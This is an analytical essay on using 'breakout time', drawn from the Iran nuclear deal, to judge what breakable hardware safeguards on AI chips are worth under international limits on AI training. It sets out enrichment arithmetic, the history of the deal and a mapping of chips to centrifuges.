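# Breakout time as a measure of what breakable safeguards on AI chips are worth

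## Safeguards on AI chips that a state could break

AI chips are processors specialised for training and running AI models, and most of them sit in data centres. Researchers and legislators have proposed hardware safeguards for these chips, which are mechanisms built into or around a chip to verify or restrict its use. The research literature calls them "hardware-enabled mechanisms". They could let one government check that another keeps to an agreed limit on AI training. But a state that has the chips in its own buildings could probably defeat the safeguards eventually. One measure of this problem is breakout time, the time from a state's decision to break the rules until it completes a training run that the rules forbid. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where the negotiators of the 2015 deal with Iran wanted to keep the country at least a year away from having the material for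 one bomb.

### Why limits on training count operations

Developers train an AI model by having computers repeatedly adjust billions of numbers inside it until its output fits the training data. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second and is usually compared with that of the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts at 990 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic.

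Nobody trains a leading model on a handful of chips, because it would take far too long. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take a single H100 about 3,200 years at full speed. A hundred thousand H100s could finish it in twelve days at full speed, and in somewhat longer in practice, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as the typical scale for frontier developers. The chips also need very fast links, since each works on part of the job and has to keep exchanging results with the rest.

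This need for hardware gives governments something to regulate. Chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and send abroad. Chips also come from very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies essential machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that large training runs draw enough power to be visible from outside, and that a count of operations is at least a rough measure of what a model can do.

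Several existing and proposed rules set thresholds in FLOP. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. A 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP. Neither rule bans runs above its threshold, but a draft agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States would. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

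These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, was trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models already above their threshold. They would prefer to limit a model's abilities rather than its training compute, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training the model.

The draft would also require any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so cheating with a small hidden cluster would be slow. A thousand H100s would need only twelve days for 10^24 FLOP. The greater danger is therefore that a state could use large, declared data centres for a forbidden purpose, and hardware safeguards are meant to hinder that.

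### The main kinds of safeguard

An operating licence makes a chip work only while it holds valid permission. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, compares it to the product key that unlocks paid software. A security module on the chip checks for a licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. One detailed design, by the researcher James Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block produces a random number, the licensing authority signs it with a secret key, and the block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits. Because the number is new each time, an old licence can't be reused. Each licence grants a set amount of computation, and when that runs out the block cuts off logic that the chip needs. At 40,000 transistors per block,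 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of an H100. Ansari suspects that this is too few transistors once designers add defences against power analysis and voltage glitches, two standard ways of attacking small security circuits.

Location checks use the speed of light to limit how far a chip can be from a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. If the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), relays the objection that a state in control of its networks could add artificial delays. But added delay can only make a chip look farther from the server than it is. To make a chip appear somewhere else, an attacker has to extract its signing key and use it in another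 device there. The more serious objection in the CSIS analysis is that location reveals little about use. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor. A location check therefore helps to show where chips are, but it does nothing to stop a training run that exceeds a limit.

Connection limits would let a chip exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of authorised partners, and slowly with everything else. One version caps traffic outside the group at one gigabyte per second. A large training run would then stall waiting for data to move between chips. Developers keep finding ways to train with less communication, which weakens this safeguard. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Ansari also found no published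 analysis of what cap would stop frontier training while sparing legitimate scientific computing.

Metering means counting the operations a chip performs, so that its owner can prove a total or the chip can stop at a set limit. H100s already contain counters for FLOP, memory access and traffic. But engineers added them for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware can reach them, so they are poor evidence against the chip's owner.

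*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious design, a sealed housing that contains the AI chip, its memory and a second "guarantee processor". All data entering or leaving the housing must pass through this processor. It can encrypt data, sign statements about the chip's work and combine them across many chips into a claim such as "this model took less than a certain total of FLOP", without revealing anything else about the model. It can also enforce rules, including the licences, location restrictions and compute limits described above. For example, it might require a firmware update every three months and block the chip if none arrives. If sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its secret keys and, optionally, blows microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

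### What exists at the end of 2026

Location checking is the only one of the five in commercial use on AI chips at any scale. In 2025 Nvidia introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which infers a chip's position from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). On 30 November 2026 the company announced that cloud firms outside the United States that rent out its chips will have to use it. According to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, roughly the number in one frontier training cluster. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date. It also reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology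 puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best, which is enough to detect a chip smuggled to another continent.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, also targets smuggling and would require some form of check on exported AI chips. In March 2026 the chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, recalls Nvidia's own representatives saying in private, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Congress is negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence act. The version quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic audits, so it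 would not necessarily add anything new to the chip.

Parts of the other safeguards work, but none is a finished product. The right-hand column of the table gives Ansari's ratings from April 2026, in which "requires R&D" means that a safeguard is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

| Safeguard | What works already | Readiness for use against a determined state |
|---|---|---|
| Operating licence | Licences that unlock features on some commercial hardware; signed firmware on the H100 | Requires R&D |
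| Location check | Delay-based checks in software, such as Fleet Intelligence | Requires R&D for versions with strong tamper resistance |
| Connection limit | Fast links inside a group of chips, with no enforced cap outside it | Speculative |
| Metering | Performance counters meant for debugging | Requires R&D |
| Enclosure with guarantee processor | Encryption and attestation features on current AI chips | Requires R&D |

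The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are therefore the least mature. Ansari expects research and development to take 18 months to 4 years, and then about 4 more years to pass before enough chips have the mechanisms, because new chips must replace those already installed. On these figures, a programme that began at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Both figures are one group's estimate, first given in the CNAS report of January 2024 and repeated since. More than two years after that report, Ansari still found no working prototype of on-chip metering.

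### Tamper-evident, tamper-resistant and tamper-proof

A safeguard's value against the chip's owner depends on the physical protection around it, which is commonly described by one of three terms. A tamper-evident device shows lasting traces of any attempt to open or alter it, like a seal on a medicine bottle. A tamper-resistant device makes the attempt slow, costly or likely to fail, but does not guarantee failure. A tamper-proof device would withstand every attempt. Writers do not always keep these terms distinct. For example, Petrie and colleagues call their enclosure "tamper-proof", although they concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

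Few specialists expect tamper-proof hardware to hold against a major state that possesses the chips. Its laboratories can strip a chip layer by layer, probe its wires and rewrite circuits with a focused ion beam. It can work undisturbed, and it can afford to ruin samples, since a hundred H100s cost about $3 million at 2025 prices. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, a protected area inside ordinary processors, sometimes with software alone. The security features on today's AI chips were meant to protect cloud customers from one another, and CNAS observes that commercial versions are not typically designed to stop a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against state-level tampering as an open problem.

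Laboratory attacks of this sort work on one chip at a time, however, and Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a very capable state to edit or probe thousands of chips individually. Ansari worries more about a backdoor that a state inserts during design or manufacturing, since it would spread through a whole production run. Ansari concludes that the right standard against states is tamper evidence, meaning that a state might get into its chips but would leave marks that an inspector would later find. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify what countries do with their nuclear material.

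Seals that show tampering work only as long as inspectors can check them. A broken seal goes unnoticed if the state has already expelled the inspectors, and it may be found too late if the chips can run a forbidden job for months between visits. The safeguard can only delay a state that is determined to break it.

### Whether a delay is worth having

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that because their plan lets existing AI chips keep running under supervision, a country that broke the agreement might reach its goal quickly, leaving others little time to stop it. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, the same country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter interval to keep today's AI in use, and rely on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement. Hardware safeguards might lengthen that interval without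 scrapping the chips.

A safeguard that will eventually fail is still worth having if the delay it provides, called breakout time, is longer than detection time plus response time. Detection time runs from the first prohibited step until other countries are confident that it has happened, and response time runs from then until they have taken action that works.

Suppose a forbidden run takes two months, and other states need three months to be sure of it and four more to stop it. With no safeguard on the chips, the state finishes five months before the others can stop it. A safeguard that takes eight months to defeat raises breakout time to ten months, which leaves the others three months to spare. If the safeguard takes only four months to defeat, the state still finishes a month before they can stop it.

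## How breakout time worked in the Iran nuclear deal

Iran made the 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. In the deal, breakout time meant the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, excluding the time needed to build the weapon itself. The negotiators worked backwards from a target of one year to set limits on Iran's equipment and uranium stocks.

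Breakout time suited a negotiation because inspectors could count most of the quantities used to calculate it. A State Department official quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) called it "a useful metric to help quantify" American goals.

### Enrichment and separative work

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to less than 5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. Iran enriches uranium with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed to separate the two isotopes. A single centrifuge does very little enrichment, so engineers connect them in groups called cascades. Iran's cascades have roughly 170 centrifuges each. A cascade produces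 a stream of enriched gas and a stream of leftover gas, called tails, that is poor in uranium-235.

The figure for how much material a bomb needs comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards glossary, which defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, or just under 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment. Analysts round this differently, so published definitions of breakout time use figures from about 25 to 27 kg.

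The effort of enrichment is measured in separative work units, or SWU. Suppose a plant takes in a mass F of feed and turns it into a mass P of product and a mass T of tails, with uranium-235 shares of x_F, x_P and x_T. No material disappears, so:

F = P + T

F·x_F = P·x_P + T·x_T

The separative work is then:

SWU = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

By these equations, making 27 kg of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium, with tails of 0.3%, takes about 5.9 tonnes of feed and 5,200 SWU. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, rounds the figure to 5,000 SWU in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, published by the Washington Institute.

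Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes early. Natural uranium contains about 139 unwanted atoms for each atom of uranium-235. At 3.67% enrichment there are 26, and at 20% there are four. A state that holds uranium enriched to 20% has done about 90% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. A stockpile of low-enriched uranium therefore reduces the work left to do, even if the state made it for a power reactor.

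### How 5,060 centrifuges came to mean a year

In simplified form, the calculation is:

breakout time = (work needed for one bomb − work stored in enriched uranium) ÷ work the centrifuges do per year + set-up time

The deal cut Iran's installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104 and let it enrich uranium with only 5,060 of them. All had to be the first-generation model, the IR-1, which does roughly 1 SWU per year. Iran could enrich to at most 3.67% and keep at most 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level.

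About two-thirds of the weight of that gas is uranium, so the permitted stock contained around 200 kg. Enriching natural uranium to 3.67% takes about 4.7 SWU per kilogram, so the stock represented about 950 SWU of work already done. Subtracting this from 5,000 leaves 4,050 SWU, which would take the 5,060 machines 9.6 months. Iran would also have had to rearrange its cascades, because producing 90% uranium requires a different layout from producing 3.67%. Allowing a couple of months for that brings the total to about a year.

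Before the deal, Iran had about 9,000 IR-1 centrifuges running and 7.5 to 8 tonnes of uranium gas enriched to about 3.5%. Enriching that stock had already taken several times the work needed for a bomb, so subtracting the work done from the work needed would wrongly suggest that none remained. Iran would still have had to enrich some of the uranium from 3.5% to 90%. This step takes roughly 1,000 SWU if the operator is willing to waste uranium-235 by leaving a lot of it in the tails, and about 1,900 if not.

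| | Before the limits (2015) | Under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched gas in stock | 7.5–8 tonnes at about 3.5% | 300 kg at 3.67% |
| Work left for one bomb | 1,000–1,900 SWU | About 4,050 SWU |
| IR-1 centrifuges running | About 9,000 | 5,060 |
| Time to do that work | 1.3–2.5 months | 9.6 months |
| US estimate of breakout time | 2–3 months | About 12 months |

Cutting the stock of enriched uranium lengthened breakout time more than cutting the number of centrifuges. If Iran had kept its old stock and only reduced its centrifuges to 5,060, the remaining enrichment would have taken two and a half to four and a half months.

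*Coming Up Short*, a blog post from The Strategic Simplicity, gets a similar result with a more detailed model. It assumes that Iran starts with the equipment the deal permits and adds two cascades a month. Iran would then have the 1,000 kg of 3.67% uranium needed for a bomb after seven months, and would need just under two more months to enrich it to 90%. The author adds time for rearranging the cascades to get close to a year, but admits that this last step is not rigorous.

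### Why negotiators asked for a year

American negotiators had instructions to raise breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). Heinonen and Simon Henderson write in the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* that Washington expected a year to be long enough to detect a violation and then take diplomatic or military action.

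Heinonen estimated how much of the year detection might use up. If Iran did not try to hide its work, inspectors would notice within two weeks at worst, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to act formally. If Iran did hide it, detection would take much longer. Inspectors often confirm violations by wiping surfaces and analysing the dust for traces of enriched uranium, and results would take at least two months. A suspicious result would call for a second round of samples and an explanation from Iran, which would take at least another month. Heinonen thought this would leave only three or four months to act. A dispute over what the agreement meant could take many months more.

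These estimates support a margin of many months, but not twelve specifically. Domestic politics also played a part. Gary Samore, who had coordinated arms control policy in Barack Obama's White House, said the administration needed a one-year figure to sell the deal to Congress and allies. Gary Gambill quotes him in a February 2015 critique for the Foreign Policy Research Institute.

Gambill also doubted that more time would help. The United States or Israel would need only a few weeks to bomb Iran's enrichment plants, and Gambill saw little chance that diplomacy would change Iran's mind during a dash for a bomb. Iran might even be easier to deter if it expected an immediate attack. The physicist David Albright, whom Gambill quotes, gave the usual answer that a short breakout time leaves military force as the only response. A longer one allows a quick attack without requiring it.

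The IAEA had long used a similar idea to decide how often to inspect. Its glossary lists estimates of "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn a given material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The estimates assume the state has already built the necessary factories, tested its methods and made the bomb's other components.

| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
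| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 3–12 months |

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the IAEA plans to detect a diversion in roughly the time that conversion would take. Inspectors therefore need to check highly enriched uranium much more often than reactor fuel. But under this rule they could detect a diversion just as the state finished its work, too late to respond. The one-year target was more demanding because it also allowed time for a response.

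### How much the answer depends on the inputs

Nobody outside Iran knew exactly how much its centrifuges could enrich. The US government assumed 0.9 to 1.0 separative work units (SWU) per machine per year, while Iran used 0.66. But in 2014 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, said that in practice the machines yielded "less than 2 SWUs". Heinonen and Henderson thought Salehi was counting the weight of the gas instead of the uranium in it, which would make the true figure about 1.3. They concluded that breakout time under the deal could be seven or eight months.

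With 4,050 SWU left to do, the formula above gives 5,060 machines a breakout time of 14.6 months at 0.66 SWU each a year, 9.6 months at 1.0 and 7.4 months at 1.3, before any set-up time. The Brookings paper *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* defends the American assumption. It argues that Iran had little reason to run its machines below capacity, because it had been trying to build up a large stock of enriched uranium as a bargaining position. A figure of 1 SWU also fitted eight years of operating records. That seems the stronger argument, because it relies on what the plants produced and not on one official's remark.

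The amount of uranium needed per bomb is also open to question. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* assumes a 16 kg bomb core, based on a design that had circulated on the black market. Allowing for manufacturing losses, this would take 4,000 SWU. It still arrives at one year for 5,060 centrifuges because it assumes only 0.79 SWU per machine and no existing stock of enriched uranium. Combining its lower requirement with Washington's higher output per machine would give nine and a half months. The two analyses reach one year from different assumptions, so their agreement supports the figure less than it seems to.

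Critics also asked about the centrifuges that Iran would store rather than destroy. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, thought it "laughable" to suppose that Iran would leave some 14,000 of them unused in a breakout. Gambill added that Iran could undo within six months any method analysts had found for disabling them. Brookings replied that centrifuges break if engineers install them carelessly, and that Iran had added only about 11,000 even in its fastest two years. Inspectors would also quickly notice thousands of machines leaving storage. Brookings opposed destroying the stored machines, since Iran would then demand a factory for replacements, and a working factory could hide production for a secret plant.

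### Secret sites and slow violations

The one-year figure applied only to the plants Iran had declared. American intelligence agencies thought that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would more likely use secret plants, a route known as "sneak-out". Iran had already built one enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain and kept it secret until Western intelligence discovered it. Heinonen lists other projects that went unnoticed for a time, including Soviet centrifuges, a Syrian reactor and an advanced North Korean centrifuge plant.

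Breakout time can't account for a secret enrichment plant, because nobody can count the centrifuges in it. To guard against such a plant, the deal let inspectors monitor Iran's uranium mines and mills for 25 years and its centrifuge production for 20, so Iran would have needed secret sources of both uranium and centrifuges. Inspectors could also request access to any site in Iran, including military sites, with a procedure for settling disputes over access within 24 days. The Arms Control Association (2021) considered it highly unlikely that Iran could remove all traces of nuclear material in that time.

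The limits on declared plants helped a little here as well. In one of Heinonen's scenarios, Iran makes low-enriched uranium openly and finishes enriching it at a small hidden plant. A state with only 300 kg to divert would gain a much smaller head start than one with 8 tonnes.

Iran could also have shortened its breakout time gradually, which critics called "creep-out". Breakout time depended heavily on the stock limit, so Iran would have had to keep shipping out or diluting the uranium it produced. Albright expected a real breakout to begin with feigned problems at a conversion plant or delays in transport. By the time other countries were sure of the violation, Iran would be well over the limit. A cap on centrifuges is safer in this respect, because a state has to install machines to exceed it and can't do so just by reporting an accident.

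### What the number leaves out

After enriching the gas, Iran would have had to convert it to metal, shape the metal into a core and assemble a working device. When the talks ended, American intelligence agencies thought this would take about a year. Iran could do much of it while the centrifuges were still running, so the time to a complete weapon was also about a year. Other estimates differed widely. In 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, spoke of "several months", while an Israeli assessment in 2020 put it at about two years.

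One bomb is also an odd threshold, because a state with a single untested weapon invites an attack without gaining much of a deterrent, and testing the weapon would use it up. Iran would probably have wanted several, as the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* points out, and would have needed longer to make them. So for declared plants, the measure probably understated the time available. This bias is reasonable for a safety margin, but it can make a country appear closer to a usable weapon than it is.

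Breakout time also doesn't show whether a government intends to build a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) makes this its main objection. Iran's breakout time fell by at least half in the year after May 2019, yet American agencies saw no decision to make weapons. Iran announced its violations in advance and offered to reverse them in return for sanctions relief. The Arms Control Association also warned that governments that treat the production of one bomb's worth of uranium as the point of no return may use it to justify a military strike.

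The one-year breakout time was temporary. It depended mainly on the limits on centrifuge numbers and types, which were due to start expiring in January 2026. The limits on the enriched uranium stockpile and enrichment level were due to follow five years later. Critics complained that the deal gained "only" a decade. Supporters answered that Iran's enrichment capacity was to stay level until about year 13, and that closer inspection under a separate protocol had no end date.

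### From a year to less than a week

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although the IAEA had regularly reported that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to exceed them step by step. By late February 2020 breakout time had fallen to 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*. In February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring that the deal required. It then installed thousands of advanced centrifuges and enriched uranium to 60%. In March 2022 a State Department official put breakout time at as little as one week, and in May 2025 the Pentagon's intelligence agency put it at "probably less than one week".

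This history provides little evidence about whether a year was long enough, because Iran never attempted a breakout while the limits were in force. The deal broke down because a new American president rejected it, and a breakout time of two years would not have prevented that.

Later events are better evidence of how well breakout time works as a measure. It tracked Iran's capacity well, falling as the stock of enriched uranium and the number of centrifuges grew, but it became less useful as it approached the time between inspections. An unnamed American diplomat, quoted by the Crisis Group, warned that breakout time was nearing "the margin of error" because inspectors visited only about once a week. By September 2024 Iran could have made its first 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium in about a week, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of August 2024 IAEA Iran Verification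 Report* (2024) noted that inspectors might not notice promptly if Iran delayed their access.

Other countries could then no longer count on detecting a breakout in time to respond. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in later that month. In the days before the strikes, neither country's intelligence services had reported a significant shift in Iran's thinking about building a weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. The attack was a response to what Iran could do quickly, and the Arms Control Association had warned about this use of breakout estimates five years earlier. Still, Israel had several reasons to attack when it did, and a longer breakout time might not have stopped it.

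What remained of the deal ended that autumn. Britain, France and Germany restored United Nations sanctions in September, and the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal reached its scheduled end on 18 October 2025.

### What the strikes changed

The June 2025 attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. But Iran still had its enriched uranium, which the IAEA believes includes 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Iran Watch, a website run by the Wisconsin Project, calculated how long a secret plant would take to make fuel for five weapons with 3,132 advanced centrifuges, about the number Fordow was built to hold.

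| Starting material | Separative work | Enrichment time |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 19,464 SWU | About 16 months |
| Uranium at up to 5% | 5,987 SWU | About 5 months |
| Uranium at up to 60% | 561 SWU | About 2 weeks |

These times exclude building the plant and installing the machines. They show why bombing centrifuges gains little time if the stock survives, since about 97% of the necessary enrichment work has already been done on uranium at 60%. Estimates made soon after the strikes depended on how much of the stock Iran could still use. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* put breakout time at one to three months if Iran could still reach its whole stock, and at six to twelve months or more if the 20% and 60% material was destroyed or buried.

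Before June 2025, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran could build a complete bomb in three to six months. Afterwards, they estimated nine months to a year. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a second war. Two months later, the estimate was still nine months to a year, according to sources who spoke to Reuters for *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, published in the Miami Herald. The new attacks had concentrated on conventional military targets, and analysts thought much of the uranium was too deep underground to bomb.

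Outsiders can now do little more than guess at the inputs to the formula. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. On 12 June 2025 it declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency had also seen regular vehicle traffic near the tunnels where it believes Iran keeps much of its enriched uranium. The strikes probably lengthened Iran's breakout time, but they also made that time much harder to estimate and a breakout harder to detect.

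Diplomacy has not restored inspections. A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June led to 60 days of talks, which ended on 17 August without an agreement. In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). That month President Trump said the United States didn't need a deal (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026). On 6 December Iran's foreign minister said "the path of diplomacy is not closed" (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026).

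Even a much stricter deal might not restore a one-year breakout time. Strategic Simplicity estimates that if Iran gave up every centrifuge and all its enriched uranium, its breakout time would still be only six to seven months. In 2025 Iran was installing about six cascades a month, using machines that each do around 6 SWU per year. At that pace, one month's work would add more capacity than the 2015 deal allowed in total. The estimate assumes that Iran has enough centrifuges in storage or can make them quickly, which nobody outside the country has been able to check since 2021. A new agreement could recover some of the lost time by requiring that any stored machines be destroyed and that inspectors return to the factories that make them.

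## What breakout time means for AI chips

Iran's breakout time ran from when the country turned its declared plants to making weapons-grade uranium until it had enough for one bomb. For AI, analysts first have to choose the start and end points. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses "compute breakout time" for the time an actor would need to carry out "particular prohibited AI activities". This definition leaves open which activities count and when the period begins.

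Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, include breakout time among about 400 research questions but don't estimate it. They ask how long China or North Korea would need to make an H100-class chip in secret, and how long a state would need to build a covert data centre under different hardware safeguards. A state that already has chips in a declared data centre would instead have to defeat the safeguards on them. The definition of breakout time also covers this case if the prohibited activity is a training run above an agreed limit.

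### When the clock starts

A state can study how to defeat a safeguard long before it decides to use the results, and the research may even be legal. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, want security researchers to receive randomly chosen devices to test new attacks on. A government laboratory could do the same work and describe it as defensive. Breakout time is long if counted from the start of this research, but other countries could do little with that time because they would see nothing clearly forbidden.

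Breakout time as defined here starts later, when a state decides to break the rules. Anything the state has prepared by then counts as already done, like Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium. The IAEA also assumes that a state has made its preparations when it estimates conversion times. Assuming that a state already knows how to defeat a safeguard would be much harsher, because finding the method may be most of the work.

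Detection time starts with the first altered chip, the earliest step that inspectors could hope to find. Breakout time also includes any months between the decision to break out and that step, but those months give no one else time to detect or respond. Analysts have to subtract them before comparing breakout time with the time needed for detection and response.

When a state openly withdraws from an agreement, other countries know that its breakout time has started without having to detect it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues asks for 12 months' notice, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances. A notice period gives other countries time only if the withdrawing state follows the rules during it. A state could also prepare in secret and announce its withdrawal when it is nearly ready.

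### When the clock stops

The most cautious measure of breakout time ends when the forbidden run starts. Once the run is complete, the state has a file that it can copy and hide, so destroying the data centre no longer removes the model, just as bombing Iran's centrifuges did not remove its uranium. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* adds that a state could keep sending out copies while the work is still going on, so even the end of the run is a late deadline.

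People fear a dangerous ability, which might appear only after further training and testing, and putting the system to use takes longer still. Either event would describe the harm better, but outsiders would find it much harder to tell when it had happened. The Iran deal's negotiators made a similar choice when they counted uranium and left out the work of building a bomb.

Other violations need fewer chips than a large training run. Aarne and Petrie expect that a state would need many compromised chips to develop a forbidden model, but only a few to fine-tune one or run it on a small scale. Taking a protected model out of the controlled system might require just one. A safeguard that delays the development of a forbidden model by months might therefore delay the removal of a protected model by only as long as it takes to open a single device.

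Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses another end point, the moment when a country that is behind reaches the level at which the leader has paused. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind but needs twelve months to catch up, because it makes much of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes.

Gan then changes the end point to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and reaches the opposite verdict. If the follower cheats from the start of a 36-month pause and the leader does nothing, the follower overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches that end point first, in month 39.6, after the pause has ended. This breakout is therefore not decisive if only winning that race matters.

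When two countries are equal, neither needs any time to overtake the other, so Gan asks how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead equals six months of progress at full speed, cooperation never becomes worthwhile in the example. If it equals twelve months of progress, cooperation works for about the first year. Gan chose these inputs for illustration, so the change in outcome matters more than the exact number of months.

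### One timeline, many breakout times

Suppose a state begins secret research on defeating a safeguard in month 0. It decides to break the agreement in month 12, alters its first chip in month 14 and openly withdraws in month 16. The forbidden run starts in month 17 and finishes in month 19. Further work makes the model dangerous in month 21, and the state puts it to use in month 24. The table gives the breakout time in months for each choice of start and end.

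| Clock starts at | Run started | Run finished | Dangerous capability | System in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret research | 17 | 19 | 21 | 24 |
| Decision | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| First altered chip | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Open withdrawal | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

For the same events, breakout time can be anything from one month to two years, depending on when the measurement starts and ends. It is seven months from the decision to the end of the run.

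Now suppose that other countries notice nothing until the withdrawal, two months after the first altered chip, and then need four months to act. They act in month 20, a month after the run has finished. Their six months of detection and response would leave a month to spare if they began at the state's decision, but the state did nothing detectable in the first two months after it. If the real deadline is dangerous capability, the other countries act a month early.

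### Chips as centrifuges, models as enriched uranium

Most parts of the nuclear calculation have a counterpart in AI.

| Uranium | AI |
|---|---|
| Separative work, in SWU | Training compute, in FLOP |
| Centrifuges | AI chips |
| Stock of enriched uranium | Models already trained |
| Time to rearrange the cascades | Time to defeat the safeguards |
| Material for one bomb | A training run of a stated size |

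Breakout time for AI chips, as for uranium, is the remaining work divided by the speed of the machines, plus the time to set them up. Setup accounted for only a couple of months of Iran's one-year breakout time, but it could account for most of the breakout time for chips with a good safeguard.

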